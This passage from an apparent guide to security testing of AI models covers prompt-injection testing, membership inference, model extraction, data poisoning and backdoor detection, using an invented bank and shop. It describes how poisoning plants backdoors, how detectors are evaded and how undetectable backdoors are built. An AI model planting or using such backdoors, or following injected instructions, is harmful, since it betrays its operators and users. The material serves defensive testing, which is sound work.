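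Fixed tests are still useful for comparing versions, which is why the shop sends its assistant the same requests every night. The success rate of adaptive attacks can rise simply because the attacker has improved. The shop can run both, using the fixed set to detect changes and the adaptive search to estimate how exposed the assistant is. It should keep the fixed attacks away from anyone who trains or adjusts the defences.

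The cost of an adaptive test varies widely. One well-known gradient method needs about 256,000 queries to produce a single short attack string, according to figures from Nasr and colleagues. Suppose the shop instead has an automated attacker try 50 versions of an injection, each on 20 customer requests. At five cents a conversation, the 1,000 conversations would cost $50 for each harmful action tested.

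Few organisations could run a public competition, but any organisation can ask whether its supplier takes part in one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes repeated rounds of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported on, and a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on production versions of agents. However, the supplier's results don't cover the organisation's own prompt, tools and data.

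### Why permissions matter as much as the model

An injection can only do as much harm as the assistant's permissions allow. Suppose the assistant can look up any order in the shop's database, but its system prompt restricts it to discussing the current customer's orders. A successful attack can then expose every customer's address. If the order system returns only the logged-in customer's orders, the same attack can't expose other customers' addresses, even if the attacker fully controls the model.

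NIST suggests designing systems on the assumption that prompt injection will sometimes succeed. A simple way to test such a design is to bypass the language model, send forbidden requests straight to the tools, and check that the tools reject them. For example, a tester logged in as a test customer can request another customer's order. The test takes seconds and gives the same result every time, and the pass mark can reasonably be zero failures.

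Rules are harder to set for text that the assistant has good reason to read. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) separates bystanders, whose text the assistant only comes across, from participants, whose information it needs for the task. A job applicant may describe their qualifications in a CV but has no authority to tell the recruiter's assistant to hire them. Similarly, a customer may tell a shop's assistant that a parcel arrived broken, but can't declare that the manager has approved a refund. The shop should count the false approval as an attack and the broken parcel as an ordinary claim, even if the claim is a lie. Otherwise its attack success rate will include ordinary customer dishonesty, which a better model can't fix.

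Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the material the assistant read determine what it did. A vague request such as "deal with the returns inbox" is therefore riskier than a request for the status of a particular order. The tests should include the vague requests that people really make.

Ma and colleagues also found that some defences that limit an agent's actions held up better than those that try to recognise hostile text. Of five defences with strong results on fixed attacks, their adaptive attacker weakened all except Progent, which limits actions. This supports putting effort into permissions. However, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most of the evidence for such controls still comes from fixed attacks, and that nobody has yet tested them independently and adaptively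 on the scale that text filters have faced.

The other reservation is that defences can make an agent less useful. Wang and colleagues converted three realistic sets of agent tasks, including customer service, into injection tests and tried several defences with models from five families. No defence consistently kept the agent both secure and useful. If the shop's assistant can't issue refunds, attackers can't use it for refund fraud, but staff have to issue every refund themselves. The shop might let it refund up to $20 and send larger requests to a person, which caps the loss on each attack without making the assistant useless.

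### Membership inference

In a membership inference test, the tester checks whether an attack can distinguish records that were in the training data from records that were not. Models usually make smaller errors on records they were trained on, so the simplest attack calculates the model's error on each record and labels the record a "member" if the error is below a threshold.

In a more elaborate attack, the attacker trains many imitation models, some with a given record and some without, to learn how the record changes the outputs. This can require thousands of training runs, though newer versions need far fewer. NIST reports that the simple and elaborate methods have similar precision at very low false-alarm rates.

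Average accuracy is a poor measure of the danger from these guesses. Suppose the bank tests 10,000 payments from the training data and 10,000 that it held back. Attack A labels 101 payments as training data with high confidence, is right about 100 of them, and guesses at random about the rest. Its average accuracy is about 50.2%, barely better than chance. Attack B classifies 60% of the payments in each group correctly, but has the same confidence in every guess.

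Attack A exposes 100 customers almost for certain. Attack B gives only weak evidence about any particular customer, because 40% of the payments it labels as members were never in the training data. Yet average accuracy makes attack B look much worse for privacy. A better measure is the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack correctly identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members). At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, attack A identifies 1% of members, or 100 payments, while attack B identifies about 0.015%, or one or two payments.

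Guessing at random would produce equal rates, so a pass mark could limit how far the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate. Differential privacy, a method of training with carefully measured random noise, provides a mathematical version of this limit. In its strictest form, with a privacy parameter ε:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

With ε = 1, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.01% can identify at most 0.027% of members. If a supplier claimed ε = 1 and attack A worked as described, the claim would almost certainly be wrong, because a true-positive rate a hundred times the false-positive rate implies an ε of at least 4.6. That estimate is rough because it rests on a single false alarm, but the method is sound. Large values of ε guarantee very little. NIST notes that the 2020 US census used ε = 19.61, for which the formula gives a ceiling far above 100%.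 Testing can still measure how much data leaks in practice.

For a model that the bank retrains weekly, a practical test for data leakage is to plant invented records, which researchers call canaries. The bank invents 200 unusual payments, adds a random half of them to the training data, and tests whether an attacker could tell which half it used. The bank has to label the canaries realistically and keep them few so that they don't distort the model.

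How much a leak matters depends on what membership in the training data reveals. The fraud model is trained on almost every cardholder's payments, so learning that a customer is in the data tells an attacker little. A leak would matter much more if the bank trained a separate model only on customers who had fallen for scams, because criminals would want a list of those customers.

### Model inversion and data extraction

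Model inversion uses a model's outputs to infer what its training data looked like. It usually recovers a typical example of a category rather than an exact record. In a face recognition system, each category is one person, so the typical example may be a recognisable picture of that person. For the fraud model, it would be a typical fraudulent payment, which reveals little about any customer but could help a thief learn what the bank looks for.

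In a related attack, the attacker has part of a customer's record and uses the model to infer the rest. The tester gives the attacker some fields of real payments and measures how often the attacker recovers a hidden one, such as the merchant. The bank needs to compare this rate with that of the best guesses someone could make without the model. If most people in a town shop at the same supermarket, guessing it correctly is not evidence of a leak. The model passes if access to it barely improves the guesses. The test takes fairly little compute because it needs no extra training.

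A language model can sometimes repeat parts of its training data word for word. The shop didn't train its assistant, so checking for this is mainly the supplier's job. The shop has to protect the information it gives the assistant during each conversation. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60% of system prompts for some combinations of models and data. The shop can put invented customers in a test copy of its order database, then search the assistant's replies and tool calls for their details. It should keep passwords and other secrets out of the system prompt so that a leaked prompt does little harm.

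### Model extraction

In a model extraction test, the tester sends the model many inputs, records the answers, and trains a copy on both. The tester then measures how often the copy agrees with the original on new inputs. Since the bank's model allows nearly all payments, a copy that allowed everything would agree with it about 99% of the time. The tester should therefore measure agreement separately on the payments that the original blocks.

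An attacker can succeed with an imperfect copy of a model. NIST summarises a case from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. Researchers trained an imitation of the email protection company Proofpoint's filter and used what they learned to get past the real one. The bank can test for this by finding disguised inputs that fool a copy of its model and trying them on the original.

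A sensible pass mark depends on how many queries an attacker could make. A thief who can query the fraud model only by attempting real payments needs a fresh supply of stolen cards, and declined attempts attract attention. If the bank sold fraud scores to online merchants, a dishonest merchant could make 50,000 queries in an afternoon. The bank might require that a copy trained within the merchant's query limit be little more useful to a thief than guesswork. Query limits and alerts make a model harder to copy, but NIST warns that determined attackers can get around them. Differential privacy doesn't prevent copying, because it protects the training data and not the model.

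### Which tests to run again

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks, describes defences against them and recommends practices such as adaptive evaluation and privacy audits, but it is not a checklist for approving a release. ATLAS is likewise most useful as a source of realistic attacks for a test plan.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, gives more direct instructions in its *AI Testing Guide*. Version 1.0 came out in November 2025, according to Srivastava in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. OWASP's guide has separate tests for membership inference, model inversion, robustness to new data and goal alignment. Practical DevSecOps lists others from the guide, including tests for adversarial examples, direct and indirect prompt injection, and excessive agency, where an agent does more than it should. A companion page, *AI security testing*, adds model theft and the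 output of sensitive data.

The bank and the shop could divide these tests according to how often they need to run:

| Test | In NIST's taxonomy | In OWASP's guidance | When to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Yes | Yes | Automatically at every retraining |
| Membership inference | Yes | Yes | Automatically at every retraining, using planted records |
| Model inversion | Yes | Yes | At a full review, or when the training data or outputs change |
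| Model extraction | Yes | Yes | At a full review, or when query limits or outputs change |
| Prompt injection, fixed attacks | Yes | Yes | Automatically at every change, and nightly |
| Prompt injection, adaptive attacks | Yes | Yes | Automatically at every change of model, prompt or tools |
| Forbidden requests sent straight to the tools | As a design principle | Under excessive agency | Automatically at every change |
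| Attacks by human experts | Yes | Depends on the test plan | At a full review |

Retesting a retrained classifier means repeating the search for disguised payments that get past it. If the bank only replays the payments that got past last week's model, this week's model may block all of them and still fail against slightly different ones. In the invented example above, the full search takes 16 minutes, so there is little reason to skip it.

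Many automated release checks never query the model. Help Net Security recommends automating security checks before deployment, such as compliance validation and digital signing. In its example of a fraud model, the security team looks at documentation, regulations and unvetted software libraries. A model could pass all of these checks and still allow any payment under $300. For weekly releases, the pre-approved change plan should therefore specify the attack program, the fields it may alter and the number of queries it may make, so that nobody can improve a model's result by weakening the test.

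## Tests for poisoned training data and backdoors

Searching for disguised payments shows what a thief can do to a finished model. Thieves can also influence what the model learns, because each Monday's retraining takes in a week of new payments, including some of their own. Since they would profit from a worse model, this is the main security reason for a gate at retraining. The shop would run the same risk if it fine-tuned a model on customer conversations, since anyone can become a customer.

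### How a fraud ring could teach the model

The bank learns which payments were fraudulent mainly from its customers. It labels a payment as fraud if the cardholder disputes it, and as legitimate if nobody disputes it or the cardholder confirms it by text message. A fraud ring that opens its own accounts can therefore choose how its own payments are labeled.

Suppose 100 of last week's payments were late-night gift-card purchases of about $300 from a merchant new to the customer, and 40 of them were fraudulent. A simple model that blocks any pattern with a fraud rate of at least 20% would block this one. A fraud ring then makes 101 similar purchases from a gift-card shop it controls, and confirms each one when the bank asks. The fraud rate falls to 40 in 201, or 19.9%, so next week's model allows the pattern. The ring gets its money back through the shop. If card fees are 3%, the attack costs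 about $909, which four purchases on stolen cards would more than cover.

A real fraud model weighs many features, so the ring couldn't calculate the number this exactly. But the example shows why a large bank isn't much safer than a small one. If the bank handles five million payments a week, the ring's purchases are about 0.002% of the data. The other payments don't dilute the ring's purchases, because those payments don't match the pattern.

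The ring could also dispute genuine purchases. The model would then block more honest customers, and the bank might raise its threshold to stop the complaints. Or the ring could plant a backdoor. It would make payments that look thoroughly suspicious at one oddly named merchant and dispute none of them. The model may learn that the merchant's name outweighs everything else, while its treatment of other payments hardly changes.

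### How few documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by that percentage, which suggested that larger models would be harder to poison. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

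The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

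The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a company does when it retrains a model. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

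A rule that untrusted sources may supply at most 1% of the training data therefore gives less protection as the data grows. It would allow 100 untrusted examples in a dataset of 10,000, but 10,000 in a dataset of a million. A limit on the number of examples from each source makes more sense.

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour in language models, so it isn't a safe limit for a fraud model. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors planted this early survive later safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

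### When clean data makes poison work

Adding clean data can also create a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

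Extra training doesn't explain the result. When the researchers trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps, the model still gave no German answers. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German answers.

An experiment with a small image classifier is closer to the bank's situation because it used false labels. The researchers put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. After fine-tuning, the classifier misread 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, that rate rose to 60.5%. The classifier misread at most 0.3% of unpatched images as 7s, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown almost no sign of the backdoor.

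The likely explanation is that clean examples show the model what to blame. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always appear together, so the model can link German to the task and ignore the name. The clean lists have the same task but no trace of German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model, where L is the share of the hidden trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger:

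L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

In this formula, p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%. Adding unrelated clean data, with q = 0, leaves L at 3%.

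A suspicious batch of data may plant a backdoor once the bank mixes it with a normal week's payments, even if the bank trains a trial model on that batch alone and finds nothing wrong. Reviewers should therefore test the model trained on the whole mixture. The experiments used small models and poison that the researchers made themselves, so they show that the effect is possible but not how often it would happen by accident or in a real attack.

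Screening each example for harmful content is not enough either. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Controlling and filtering the data

The cheapest defence is to control who can add training data and how much each source can add. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) recommends careful data sourcing and provenance checks, among other defences. It is the final report of a multi-year research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

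The bank can't vet every payment, but it can limit the influence of any one merchant or account. If at most 20 payments from each merchant count towards a pattern, the ring in the example needs six shops instead of one. The bank could also give less weight to confirmations from accounts opened in the last six months. Waiting longer for disputes would help label genuine victims' payments correctly, since some people read their statements late. But it wouldn't stop the ring, which never disputes its own purchases, and it would slow the bank's response to new scams.

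A duplicate filter removes identical or nearly identical records. It would catch 101 purchases of exactly $300 at the same shop, but the ring can evade it by varying the amounts and times. An outlier filter removes records that look unlike the rest, including records of new scams, which the bank retrains every week to learn about. The bank should therefore send outliers to an investigator instead of deleting them automatically, at least when many of them share a merchant.

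Filters work better when the poison is more visible. A filter for unreadable text would probably catch the gibberish documents in the study by Souly and colleagues. It would catch nothing in the German experiment, because Clarke and colleagues had already discarded every answer that wasn't a properly formatted list of whole numbers. They suggest removing details that reveal an example's source, so that the model can't use them as a trigger, but they haven't tested this.

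### Comparing the new model with the old one

The bank can also run the new model and the previous one on a fixed, private set of past payments. For example, the set might have 50,000 payments, including 2,000 frauds that investigators have confirmed. If the new model allows 60 frauds that the old one blocked, and 45 of them are late-night gift-card purchases, the reviewer can start by investigating those purchases. The set must be private because an insider who knew its contents could choose a pattern that it doesn't cover. It must also stay out of the training data.

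The baseline should include the last fully reviewed version as well as last week's, as with the limits in a change plan. The bank will need to add recent scams to the test set from time to time and run the old models on those additions.

The comparison should include the models' scores as well as their decisions. If a fraudulent payment's score falls from 95 to 65 and the bank blocks everything above 60, comparing only the decisions would miss the change.

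There is some evidence that this works for language models. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned versions of a small model to write code and planted a backdoor in some of them. The backdoor made the code contact the wrong web address when the prompt contained a secret phrase. One test ran the original and fine-tuned models on six example tasks and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. Without knowing the secret phrase, a larger language model read these lists and flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored versions. The backdoor apparently affected the model's probabilities even when it was inactive. However, the example tasks were the same kind that the backdoor affected, so the test might miss a backdoor that acts only on a different kind of task.

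### Searching for the trigger

A trigger search looks for an input that makes the model change its behaviour. For the fraud model, the bank can try every merchant name. It takes 200 known frauds, replaces the merchant in each with one from its list, and records how much the scores fall. With 20,000 merchants, this requires four million scores, which take about 67 minutes at a millisecond each. Some names will lower the scores for good reason, because fraud is rare at some merchants, such as dentists. A reviewer should look for merchants that lower the scores far more than their history justifies. This search would miss a trigger that combines several fields, such as a particular amount at a particular minute.

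A name that lowers the scores isn't proof of an attack. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop similar weaknesses without any tampering, when they learn a misleading shortcut from their data. A thief can exploit an accidental weakness too, so the bank should fix it either way.

Nobody can try every phrase on a language model, so a scanner needs clues. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses three:

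- Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner prompts the model with special markers from its chat format, which can make it repeat parts of those examples, including the trigger.
- The trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and makes its output much more predictable.
- Part of a trigger often works, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

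The scanner collects the memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases, and ranks them by how strongly they show these signs. It needs the model's weights, so the shop can't use it on its supplier's model. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports a low false-alarm rate, but gives no figures in its announcement. Khilar (2026) says in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that the best published method of this type, apparently Microsoft's, found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms.

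The scanner may do worse when the trigger is a theme instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a backdoored model leaks its poisoned data, using a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated samples was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have activated it.

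A scanner that doesn't need the weights can also fail when its assumptions are wrong. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such detector, BEAT, which failed on six models because their backdoors worked differently from the kind it was designed to find.

### Inspecting the weights and internal activity

A tester can examine how fine-tuning changed the weights instead of guessing which inputs might trigger a backdoor. Bulut used a program to produce a one-page summary of the changes, listing the tokens they affected most. A language model then compared the summary with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. Khilar measured how strongly the changes in a model's early layers acted on each token, and compared the results with the same measurements from several clean fine-tuned models. The token that stood out most was usually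 part of the trigger.

| Method | What the tester needs | Backdoored models found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of weight changes (Bulut) | Trusted original model, clean fine-tuned models, example tasks | 40 of 47 (85%) | 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%) |
| Trigger token read from weights (Khilar) | Trusted original model, clean fine-tuned models | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models with a correction, 2 of 6 without |
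| Trigger search that runs the model (reported by Khilar) | The model's weights | 36 of 41 (88%) | None |

Clean models trained with different settings can look suspicious, and the correction in the second row adjusts for this. A company that changes its training settings between releases could see the same problem. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

These rates come from small models and particular backdoors. Bulut's main results are for a model with 270 million weights. His method found none of 48 backdoored adapters, which are small add-on matrices that many companies train instead of changing the whole model. It also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the web address. Khilar's 14 successes were on models of roughly similar size. An attacker who knew Khilar's method could also defeat it. When Khilar trained eight backdoored models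 to keep the telltale measurement low, the method identified none of their triggers, although the backdoors still worked every time.

Reese and colleagues similarly found that weight analysis was much less effective on large models. It was fast and worked best on small models when testers had clean ones for comparison. Trigger search needed more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. They consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models.

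Testers can also watch a model's internal activity as it processes an input. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Patterns in their internal activity separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which simple detectors did similarly well on deliberately backdoored models, even without examples of the trigger. But these detectors recognise a backdoor as it activates, so they will miss it if the trigger never appears in the tests before release. They are more useful for monitoring a live model, provided the operator has access to its internal activity.

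If a scanner finds a backdoor, the bank shouldn't try to repair the model. Reese and colleagues report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor reliably without harming normal performance, or be certain that nothing remains. It is safer to return to a version from before the poisoning, remove the suspect data and retrain.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better scanners will not make every backdoor detectable. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a loan-approval model. The company hides a backdoor in the model, then sells applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

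Their most general proof covers a tester who can only send inputs and read the answers. It relies on the fact that only the holder of a private key can create a valid digital signature. The company adds a signature checker to the model, and the checker treats some digits of each application as a signature on the rest. If h is the original model, the backdoored one works like this:

- If the signature is valid, give the answer the attacker wants.
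- Otherwise, give the answer h(x).

A tester without the key cannot feasibly find an input on which the two models differ. The proof applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The proof doesn't show that the checker is hidden from someone who examines the model's structure.

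Another proof covers testers who have all the weights and the training data, but only for two simple types of network with one hidden layer and randomly chosen first-layer weights. The dishonest company follows the agreed training procedure, except that it picks the "random" weights to contain a secret pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. The proof doesn't cover deep networks trained in the usual way, which are what companies normally use.

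*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed, and whose later layers do not exaggerate or erase differences between inputs too much. Even a tester with unlimited computing power would do little better than guessing whether such a model had a backdoor. This backdoor instead lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as almost the same.

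Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions. The backdoor is well hidden, but someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those it provides, so it gives its owner no special advantage.

### What defenders can still do

In all of these proofs, the attacker trains the model. The fraud ring is in a much weaker position because it can only contribute data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that an attacker who works only through the labels of training examples can't plant a backdoor with this kind of cryptographic protection. If training can teach the model the secret rule from labelled examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the model won't learn it either, and the attack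 fails.

This gives the bank only limited reassurance, because the defender needs examples of payments that do and don't activate the backdoor. The bank may get examples that activate it only after thefts. Kaneko's proof concerns reconstructing the rule from such examples and doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor before release.

Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that does arithmetic modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out u. Each of the three questions looks random, so all three answers are right about 61% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes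 the most common answer. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular x and y gains nothing, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

The same approach can neutralise a backdoor, but only if the correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Fraud may not follow any such pattern closely enough, and the bank would struggle to prove that it did.

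A company that hires a contractor to train its model has another option, suggested in the 2022 paper. It can specify the training procedure, supply the random numbers itself, and require a mathematical proof that the contractor followed the procedure. Producing the proof takes much more computation than the training alone. The method suits a company that is only renting computing power, but a company that is paying for the contractor's expertise may not know enough to specify the procedure.

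## From test results to a decision

No test can find every backdoor or every way to disguise a stolen card, so a signatory always decides on incomplete evidence.

### Setting the pass mark

ETSI requires operators to choose security controls in line with their "corporate risk tolerance", taking cost into account, but gives no figures. The bank can calculate a pass mark from the losses it is willing to bear. Suppose thieves attempt 1,000 disguised payments a week, averaging $500 each. Each percentage point on the attack success rate then costs the bank $5,000 a week. If the bank will tolerate losses of up to $75,000 a week from this fraud, the pass mark is 15%, the limit it set in its change plan before any testing.

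The pass mark also needs a margin for chance. In the bank's evidence package, 28 of 200 disguised payments got through, or 14%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 20%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 15%, the bank could accept at most 21 of 200, or 10.5%. With 2,000 test payments, it could accept 273, or 13.7%. This rule gives the model team a reason to run larger tests. Under a plain limit of 15%, a bad model can pass a small test by luck.

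The plan should specify what happens when a result is neither a clear pass nor a clear fail. Early results for GPT-6 Astra were so strong that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI announced steps in response while testing continued. The bank could similarly treat 28 of 200 as a fail until a larger test gives a clear result.

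The shop's results have an extra source of error because another language model often judges whether an attack on the assistant succeeded. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) gives each attack success rate a margin of error equal to the judge's error rate for that type of attack. If the judge is right 90% of the time and the measured rate is 14%, the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. When a result is close to the pass mark, a person should check the judge's decisions. The bank doesn't have this problem because it can see directly whether its model blocked a payment.

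### Comparing the new version with the old

A fixed pass mark doesn't compare a model with the alternative, which for a retrained model is usually the version already in service. Testers should run both versions on the same attacks and look at the cases where the results differ. Suppose the new version lets through 28 disguised payments and the old one 24. The new version missed six that the old one blocked, and blocked two that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this bad for the new one would occur about 14% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a decline. In the dispute between the CISO and the head of card payments, the split was 60 to 20, which chance can't plausibly explain.

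Some important tests are much smaller. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally capable, chance alone would still favour the newer one by at least that much nearly one time in five.

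A large gap is easier to interpret. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer worked, then launched new automated attacks.

The pass mark and the comparison with the old version can support different decisions. If both versions fail but the new one does better, refusing it keeps the worse model in service, so it usually makes more sense to release the new version with extra safeguards and a deadline for repairs. If the new version passes but is clearly worse than the old one, the model team should find out why before release, because a sudden decline may be a sign of poisoned data.

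### What a clean test proves

Sometimes every attack in a test fails. Suppose each attack has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that n attacks in a row all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table applies it to the shop's assistant, again assuming five cents a conversation.

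| Attacks, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | $1.50 |
| 300 | 1% | $15 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $150 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $1,500 |

After 300 clean trials, the true success rate could therefore still be 1%, and the bound is much weaker for any single kind of attack. If the 300 trials cover 30 kinds, with ten trials each, the success rate for one kind could be as high as 26%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the 3/n rule applies to subgroups of patients in the same way. A result can also look clean because the testers missed successful attacks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial with no recorded side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. For the shop, looking thoroughly includes checking tool calls as well as replies.

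Attackers also learn from failures and repeat whatever works, which violates the formula's assumption that attacks are independent and drawn at random from the same pool as the test. If one wording in 1,000 gets the assistant to issue a refund, an attacker who finds it can reuse it, and almost every later attempt may succeed.

*Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) studied automated attackers that remember their failed attempts. Their success rate rose faster over a conversation than that of the comparison attackers, whose success rate often levelled off early. Simply trying more times also helps an attacker. In *Red-Bandit* (2025), an automated attacker's success rate was roughly 24% to 37% after one attempt and 86% to 98% after ten.

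Testers can break the assumption of independence too. If they write 30 attacks and make ten slight variations on each, they may have little more than 30 independent trials, which puts the bound close to 10% instead of 1%. The test report should therefore give the number of distinct attacks as well as the total.

### The weekly check for poisoned data

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when poisoning is rare. Suppose fraud rings poison 1% of the bank's weekly training runs, and the bank's check catches 80% of the poisoned runs and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. These figures are invented, and a real bank would not know what share of its runs were poisoned.

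Out of 10,000 runs, 100 are poisoned, and the check flags 80 of those. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean runs. Only 80 of the 575 flagged runs, or about 14%, are really poisoned. If p is the share of runs that are poisoned, d the share of those that the check catches, and f the share of clean runs that it flags, the formula is:

share of flagged runs that are poisoned = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The other 20 poisoned runs pass, so the chance of releasing a poisoned model in any one week is 0.2%. If the bank never releases a flagged model, the chance that at least one poisoned model ships in a year is:

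1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^52 = 1 − 0.998^52 ≈ 10%

The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Change | Flagged runs a year | Share of flagged runs that are poisoned | Chance of a poisoned release in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 14% | 10% |
| 0.1% of runs are poisoned | 2.6 | 1.6% | 1% |
| 5% of runs are poisoned | 4.6 | 46% | 41% |
| Check catches 50% | 2.8 | 9% | 23% |
| Check catches 95% | 3.1 | 16% | 2.6% |
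| Check flags 1% of clean runs | 0.9 | 45% | 10% |
| Check flags 10% of clean runs | 5.6 | 7% | 10% |

The false-alarm rate doesn't affect the last column directly, but frequent false alarms can make reviewers careless. If they release half of the poisoned models that the check flags, the yearly chance of a poisoned release rises from 10% to 27%.

The bank could make the check more sensitive, so that it catches 90% of poisoned runs but flags 15% of clean ones. That would roughly halve the yearly chance of a poisoned release, to 5%. It would also cause 99 extra false alarms for each extra poisoned run it caught. At $10,000 per false alarm in delay and investigation, the stricter setting is worthwhile only if a poisoned release would cost the bank more than $990,000.

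These sums also treat each week as independent, but a ring that gets past the check once can use the same method again the next week. The 80% figure comes from poison that the testers made themselves, and a ring that knew how to avoid the check every time would raise the yearly chance of a poisoned release to 41%. A bank with 40 models, each facing the original rates, should expect about four poisoned releases a year.

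### Approving with conditions

A condition usually adds a safeguard to make up for a weakness in the model. For example, ETSI requires an operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it. Some safeguards apply only to certain users. OpenAI has the model refuse a wider range of requests for help with hacking from accounts the company considers higher risk.

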